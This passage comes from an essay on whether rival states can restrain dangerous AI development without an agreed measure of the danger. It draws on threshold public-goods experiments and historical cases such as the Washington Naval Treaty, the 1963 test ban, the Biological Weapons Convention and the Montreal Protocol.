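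Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or for both. An on-screen spinning wheel set each unknown value at the end, with every value in the range equally likely. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three narrower ranges for the threshold, with 100 new students for each. The table combines the two experiments.

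| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the threshold did great harm unless the range was very narrow, but uncertainty about the loss did none. With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to succeed still had between a 30 and an 80 per cent chance. With a range of 140 to 160, no group had any chance, because none contributed even 140. In the two treatments with the widest range, four of the 20 groups had a small chance, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

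The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each additional chip within the range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip returns, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty therefore turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the students would all have been better off if everyone had bought more, but each did better by leaving it to the others.

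Barrett and Dannenberg calculated where this change should occur. Buying another expensive chip is worthwhile for an individual if the range is no wider than:

X / (c − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the buyer's own return from it. The 145–155 range is 10 chips wide and the 140–160 range is 20, so the calculation correctly predicted which range would lead to cooperation. It was less accurate about how far cooperation would fall, because many students bought all their cheap chips in the wider ranges, where in theory they should have contributed nothing.

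Uncertainty also made people less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students contributed at least what they had pledged. With the widest range and a fixed loss, only 18 per cent did, although the average pledge was slightly higher. Many said they had made proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute, which is the kind of misrepresentation that Fearon described.

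A focal point, or an obvious number to settle on, probably helped players cooperate in these experiments, but the incentive to reach the threshold seems to have mattered more. With a threshold of 150 and ten players, 15 chips each is the obvious solution, and 56 per cent of students chose exactly that. With a range of 145 to 155, a group needed 155 chips to be safe. Cooperation largely survived, even though ten people cannot divide 155 equally in whole chips.

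### Replications and limits

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier experiment in which students in groups of six received €40 each and had ten rounds to contribute. A group whose total contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90 per cent of the money its members had left. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. For other groups, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240. Only four groups in 20 contributed at least €120 when students knew the odds of each value, and one group in 20 did when they did not know the odds.

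Unknown odds are closer to the situation with AI. They also made a group's first contributions more important. One group that contributed €6 in the first round ended with €26, while another that began with €14 reached €118. Players who were unsure about the target looked to each other for guidance, so a small early show of restraint may help more when the danger is poorly understood.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated this game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups had on average a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss when the threshold was known and a 42 per cent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 made almost no difference. Narrowing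 it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each treatment, the improvement could have been due to luck. Even then, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, although about $2 more from each member would have guaranteed success.

The 42 per cent is much higher than the near-zero success rate in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, partly because the games were designed differently. A group that contributes $101 when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240 has a 42 per cent chance of success, whereas a group that contributed less than 100 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had no chance. Hurlstone and his colleagues also point to evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. A vague warning may therefore be better than no warning, even if it does not raise contributions enough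 to prevent the catastrophe.

Dannenberg and colleagues cite exceptions found by other researchers. McBride found that uncertainty about a threshold can increase contributions when the benefit is large enough, and Kotani and colleagues found that a moderate amount of uncertainty can help. Uncertainty about timing may also be less harmful. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) describes an experiment in which a roll of the dice decided when the game ended. A review of such work by Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, concludes that uncertainty about timing or impact sometimes helps cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold generally hurts it.

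Fernández Domingos and colleagues also built a model in which players can pay to learn the threshold. Groups were more successful when this information was cheap and less successful when it was expensive. In the model, an individual never gains more from information than the cost of contributing, because information is useful only if it changes that individual's decision. Groups cooperated at lower levels of risk when buyers shared what they had learned, though false information undid some of the benefit. This suggests that a government might spend too little on measuring a danger if it considers only its own decisions. However, the model has no human players, and its agents copy whichever strategies have been successful, so they represent governments only crudely.

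All of these experiments used volunteers, mostly students, playing for the price of a meal or two. The players were anonymous, had equal resources and trusted the experimenters to state the rules correctly. Their most serious difference from states is that they were not rivals. A student who bought too many chips lost a few euros but did not become vulnerable to the other nine. A country that holds back on AI may fall behind a rival that it fears, so cooperation between states could be harder than in the laboratory even with a known threshold. But governments can inspect, punish and negotiate for years, and the students could do none of these things.

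### Shared ideas before agreed figures

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler offered a different account of how the superpowers came to cooperate. He credited an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, developed the idea that two enemies could both be safer if each could survive an attack and strike back. By this reasoning, weapons that threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, including missile defences, could make war more likely.

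These experts had no nuclear war to study, so they relied on theory and imagined scenarios. Some joined or advised the Kennedy administration, which adopted many of their ideas. They also discussed these ideas with Soviet scientists at unofficial meetings. According to Adler, this common understanding made the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences possible. The two governments did not officially exchange figures for their forces until 1979.

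Adler's account challenges the claim that agreement on a quantity came first. The strategists told governments which numbers mattered and why. A count of missile defences would have meant little to someone who thought defences could only make people safer. In terms of the arms game, the experts helped each side see that mutual restraint was possible and expect the other to see it too.

But the theory spread when some numbers were already available. By the time the two governments negotiated, the United States was already counting silos by satellite, and everyone knew roughly what a warhead could do to a city. It is also hard to tell how far the theory persuaded Soviet leaders, and Nitze thought it did not. They may have accepted limits on defences because defences were expensive and the United States seemed likely to build better ones.

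### Harmful and tolerable uncertainty about AI

In theory, rivals can cooperate without knowing exactly how bad a catastrophe would be, provided that even the lowest plausible estimate would justify restraint. This was true for the students who faced a loss of €10 to €20, because a fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and was worth paying even if the loss turned out to be €10. The uncertainty would have mattered far more if the range had started at zero. Estimates of the danger from AI start near zero, so the experiment gives little reassurance that rivals would cooperate on AI.

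Uncertainty about where the catastrophe begins is more harmful, because each side can tell itself that one more step will probably be safe. With AI, the threshold might be a level of capability at which people lose control of a model, and nobody knows what that level is. Pachocki's perplexity window is narrow, but it marks where he expects new abilities, and the danger may begin elsewhere.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also connected, because in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula the range of possible thresholds that people can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. In theory, if the loss had been €95 instead of €15, people could have cooperated knowing only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Governments that disagree about the size of the danger would therefore also disagree about how much evidence they need before they act. A government that expects AI to cause human extinction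 could have good reason to stop well before it knows where the danger begins, while one that expects a manageable accident would want a much more precise warning.

Uncertainty about a rival can be as harmful as uncertainty about the threshold. In the arms game, two governments that privately feared the same disaster raced because neither knew what the other believed. They could remove this uncertainty by showing their fears in ways that are hard to fake, without first agreeing on an estimate of the danger. Uncertainty about whether a rival is complying is harder to remove, because the monitoring needed may reveal too much.

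Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that when nature's threshold is uncertain, governments should create their own incentives, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty. If the penalty exceeds the gain from staying out, each country will want to join as long as it expects the others to. For AI, governments could back a limit on chips or training compute with such a penalty, but they would have to detect violations and be willing to punish them.

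## Historical cases with and without an agreed measure

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games were not rivals, so the argument also has to be tested on rival states. One clear case of restraint without an agreed measure would refute the strong reading of the argument, that restraint requires such a measure. An arms race between states that could count each other's weapons would show only that an agreed measure does not guarantee restraint.

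A historical case counts against the need for an agreed measure only if the states were rivals and gave up something they might have wanted. Rivals can agree on how much of something each has, such as warship tonnage, without agreeing on how much harm it could do.

| | Rivals limited themselves | Rivals did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed count of the weapons** | Battleships, 1922–36 | British and German battleships, 1906–14; American and Soviet warheads in the 1970s and 1980s |
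| **No agreed measure of the danger** | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, from 1963; American biological weapons, from 1969; ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1987 | American and Soviet missiles during the missile gap; Soviet biological weapons after 1972 |

### Battleship tonnage and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger battle fleets. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming ships that each country should scrap. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total weight, measured as displacement, of each navy's capital ships (its largest gun-armed warships). It capped replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (treaty text in Foreign Relations of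 the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

The negotiators defined a ton as 2,240 pounds and a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores but no fuel. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navy had given them. Each country had to tell the others the dimensions and displacement of every replacement ship. The treaty did not provide for inspections, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide during that time.

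Tonnage was only a rough guide to danger. Japanese strategists doubted that a fleet with 60 per cent of America's tonnage could win a battle in the Pacific, and many wanted 70 per cent. According to a history of the naval treaties from the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the lower figure once the United States and Britain agreed to limit the fortification of their Pacific islands. An American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker, so the same 315,000 tons protected Japan better after this concession.

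The countries scrapped ships as the treaty required, and their naval budgets fell. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers and other smaller warships, only their size, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The major navies then built cruisers up to those limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complained that the conference had created a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although wartime experience had given European navies no reason to want it. The article put their number at about seventy and expected navies to respond with larger destroyers and better-armed aircraft carriers. Kaplan predicted a similar shift in AI, arguing that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

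The naval powers failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. Japan received 69.75 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften the heavy cruiser limit, the United States agreed not to finish the last of its own until 1938, which would leave Japan with 72.2 per cent of the American level in 1935. The negotiators could hardly have made this trade without a common unit.

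Japan left the system despite the common unit. On 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of another conference after Britain and the United States refused to allow it an equal fleet. Battleships were still as easy to count as in 1922, but Japan had since invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Governments in the Depression had also begun to see shipbuilding as a way to revive their economies. The ratio may have done some harm by giving Japanese opponents of the treaties a precise public statement of their country's lower status.

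Money is another possible explanation for the treaty's early success. Britain could not afford to continue the naval race, and could not safely stop while others went on. President Warren Harding also had domestic reasons to act, since Congress had called for a conference and he wanted to reassert his leadership. These motives explain why governments wanted a limit, but the governments still needed a unit of measurement to write one, because they intended to keep some battleships and scrap the rest.

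### Two arms races with known numbers

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that navies soon compared themselves by the number of "dreadnoughts" they had. Outsiders could count Germany's in advance because German law set the building rate. The Navy Bill of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the 1908 bill provided for four (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Britain also had a public rule, the two-power standard, which called for its navy to have more modern battleships than the next two navies combined.

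These published numbers did not prevent a panic. In late 1908 the British Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received early promises of contracts and were gathering materials for ships they were not due to start until April 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that these reports were accurate. Trevor Dawson, a British arms executive, gathered intelligence for the Admiralty. When a shipyard in Danzig refused him entry, he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel.

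The Admiralty inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. Germany's published timetable implied 13, but with faster building it might have 17, or even 21. The British public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually agreed to eight new ships, up from two the year before. Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in spring 1912.

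The Admiralty was right about the early start but wrong about how fast the ships would be built. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because armour plate arrived late. A defender of the argument could therefore say that Britain had an incomplete measure, like the American analysts who could see Soviet silos but had to guess how many more would follow.

However, the two countries kept building after the numbers became clearer. They held several rounds of talks, the last serious ones in 1912. Britain wanted to preserve a clear superiority at the lowest possible cost, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval expansion, blocked any deal that Britain would accept. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British total, short of the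 two-thirds that Tirpitz had aimed for.

The Anglo-German naval race shows that an agreed count is not sufficient for restraint. Historians disagree about how much Germany influenced British naval policy, since Britain also had an empire to defend, but both countries could count each other's ships and still kept building. They never fully shared an assessment of the threat, so the case does not show whether one would have been sufficient. British leaders feared that defeat at sea could lead to invasion or starvation, while Tirpitz saw his fleet as a deterrent that would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal.

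American and Soviet arsenals also grew while each side knew many of the other's numbers. The United States had 1,710 land-based and submarine missile launchers when it signed SALT I in 1972 and the same number in 1979. In between, both countries put multiple warheads on many of their missiles. The competition had moved to something the treaty did not limit, as it had with cruisers in the 1920s. By Mikhailov's account, the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986.

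### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive. The explosions spread radioactive fallout around the world. Public alarm grew after an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat.

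Scientists could measure the radioactivity in milk, wheat and bone, but they disagreed about how many people it would harm. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, American and British expert committees issued reports in June 1956 that were reassuring about genetic damage, but they strongly disagreed about the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. When a United Nations committee then took up the question, American and British scientists tried to guide it towards a reassuring conclusion, and Japanese and Soviet scientists resisted.

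Estimates of the harm from fallout depended heavily on the effect of very small doses. Suppose fallout gave each of the 3 billion people then alive a hypothetical one-in-a-million extra chance of a fatal cancer. It would kill 3,000 people. If there were a safe dose and fallout stayed below it, it would kill nobody. Scientists could therefore accept the same measurements of radioactivity in milk and still disagree about how many people would die.

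The three governments informally stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had still not agreed on how many people fallout would kill, and Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, argued that they did not need to. The number of cancers might seem small, he said, but "it is not a statistical issue", because the loss of even one life should concern everyone. In the same address he estimated that a full nuclear exchange, a danger the treaty left in place, could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour.

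The treaty's three original parties have not tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere since signing it. France and China stayed outside the treaty and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980, respectively, under growing international pressure. Higuchi adds that no newly declared nuclear country has tested in the atmosphere.

The treaty allowed governments to continue testing underground, so they gave up less than it might suggest. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, promised an active underground testing programme and reported that tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. The United States could also detect violations with its own instruments, because the treaty did not ban the tests that would have required inspections.

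The Cuban missile crisis probably helped too. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev gave up his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, about two months after the crisis. But fear of war does not explain why the governments banned only the tests that spread fallout, and they had first stopped testing four years before the crisis. In an ADST oral history (2016), the American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky recalled pressure in 1958 to end at least the atmospheric tests, with big demonstrations in England.

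Even if these explanations are right, an agreed measure isn't necessary, because rivals limited a dangerous activity without agreeing on how dangerous it was. Having a substitute that required little sacrifice may have made the decision easier. The explanations do suggest a narrower claim, that rivals can manage without an agreed measure only when they give up little by showing restraint.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

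In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The two governments had not exchanged stockpile figures and had no common estimate of what the weapons would do in a war. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

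The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins, except in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose. It sets no numerical limit and requires no routine inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States destroyed its weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek,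 wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old weapons sites in 1991.

Nixon's decision is strong evidence that one government can give up a class of weapons without an agreed measure. It is weaker evidence about restraint between rivals, since only one of them held back. His advisers also considered the weapons he gave up to be of little use.

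The Soviet programme fits the weak reading of the argument, that restraint is less likely to last without a measure. But an agreed estimate of how many people anthrax could kill would not have stopped the cheating, and might have made the weapon more attractive. The treaty's main weakness was verification. A weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory from outside, and counting stocks would have given little reassurance, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample.

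### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Estimates of the damage varied widely over the next decade. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at about 16 per cent in 1979, but at 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

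The following year three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, and satellite maps soon showed a "hole" larger than the continental United States. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in the winds or the solar cycle.

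Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying through the Antarctic ozone hole to find its cause. Industrial countries agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. A few weeks later, the scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators had not relied on the unexplained hole.

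The protocol did have a unit for the chemicals themselves. Each country multiplies the tonnes of every CFC it uses by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results:

Controlled total = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

Under the Montreal Protocol, CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1 and CFC-113 has one of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of each count as 180 weighted tonnes in total. The negotiators needed this unit to compare different CFCs because they wanted to allow some of them. However, the unit covers only the chemicals' relative effects, so governments could not tell from it how much ozone the world would lose or how many people would develop skin cancer as a result.

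The protocol has worked well. Every member of the United Nations has joined, later amendments turned the cut into a near-complete phase-out, and scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. When global emissions of CFC-11 unexpectedly rose in the 2010s, researchers detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

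Industry had good reasons to cooperate. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, began to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, an incentive of the kind Barrett and Dannenberg recommend. Most importantly, giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to attack. The case shows that governments can act before they agree on the size of a danger, but it is weak evidence about whether military rivals would do so.

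### Reagan, Gorbachev and nuclear winter

In 1983 relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst in two decades. Four years later President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Each government had been able to count the other's long-range launchers reliably since the 1970s, so gaining that ability cannot explain why their leaders changed course in the mid-1980s.

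New calculations of the effects of nuclear war may have contributed. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four other American scientists published a paper in *Science* on nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the interiors of continents to well below freezing, in one scenario after an attack of 100 megatons, a small fraction of the world's arsenals. Sagan suggested elsewhere that the danger might begin somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Soviet scientists also found severe cooling with their own model.

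Other scientists soon disputed the results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider predicted much milder and shorter cooling, using a more detailed model of the atmosphere. The predicted cooling depended on how much smoke the fires would produce and how high it would rise. American planners could offer little help with either question because they had left fire out of their damage estimates.

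Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a strong stimulus to act. His recollection more than a decade later is limited evidence, and Reagan's thinking had begun to change before the *Science* paper appeared. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The next month, some Soviet officials apparently feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, but historians disagree about how serious the scare was. In January 1984 Reagan publicly called for dialogue. He and Gorbachev declared in Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, the statement that three presidents repeated in Shenzhen in 2026.

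There are many rival explanations. The Soviet economy was struggling, Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident gave him direct experience of radioactive contamination. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. When the two leaders limited their missiles, their negotiators relied on declared numbers and detailed inspections. The resulting treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

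This case is therefore weak evidence against the claim that an agreed measure is necessary. It is better evidence about the order of events, because the leaders became more afraid of nuclear war without first agreeing on a new estimate of its effects, and their negotiators worked out the treaty's numbers afterwards.

### Visible signs without an agreed size

A defender of the necessity claim can object that some of these dangers were easier to observe than they seem. Anyone with the right instrument could detect fallout in milk, and the ozone hole was visible on a map. Rivals may not have agreed on a number for the harm, but they had physical evidence that neither could easily deny.

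This is true of fallout and ozone, and it helps explain why the public acted before the experts agreed. Parents did not need an estimate of cancer deaths to object to strontium-90 in their children's milk. But the objection replaces the original claim, that rivals must agree on how large a danger is, with the weaker claim that they need only common evidence that it exists. Under the weaker claim, their estimates of its size can still differ by a factor of ten or more.

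The weaker claim is almost true by definition if any kind of evidence counts as a sign, since governments rarely give something up for no reason. If only observed harm counts, Nixon's decision is a counterexample, because no epidemic or germ attack prompted it. However, nerve gas had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in a 1968 accident, which drew public attention to chemical and biological weapons together. Visible evidence therefore seems to encourage restraint, but it isn't strictly necessary.

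Even the successful agreements that used a measure do not give the original claim enough support. The naval powers agreed on battleship tonnage, the SALT negotiators on launchers, and the governments in Montreal on weighted tonnes of CFCs. In each case the parties agreed on a unit for the thing they were limiting, without settling how much harm it would do. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests needed no such unit because the permitted number was zero.

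The objection that these governments and companies gave up little is harder to answer. Governments that gave up atmospheric tests could still test underground, Nixon gave up weapons his advisers did not value, and the makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell. None of these cases shows rivals giving up a weapon they considered decisive without an agreed way to count it. The Washington treaty came closer to requiring such a sacrifice, since many admirals still regarded battleships as the core of a fleet, but its negotiators could use tonnage as a measure.
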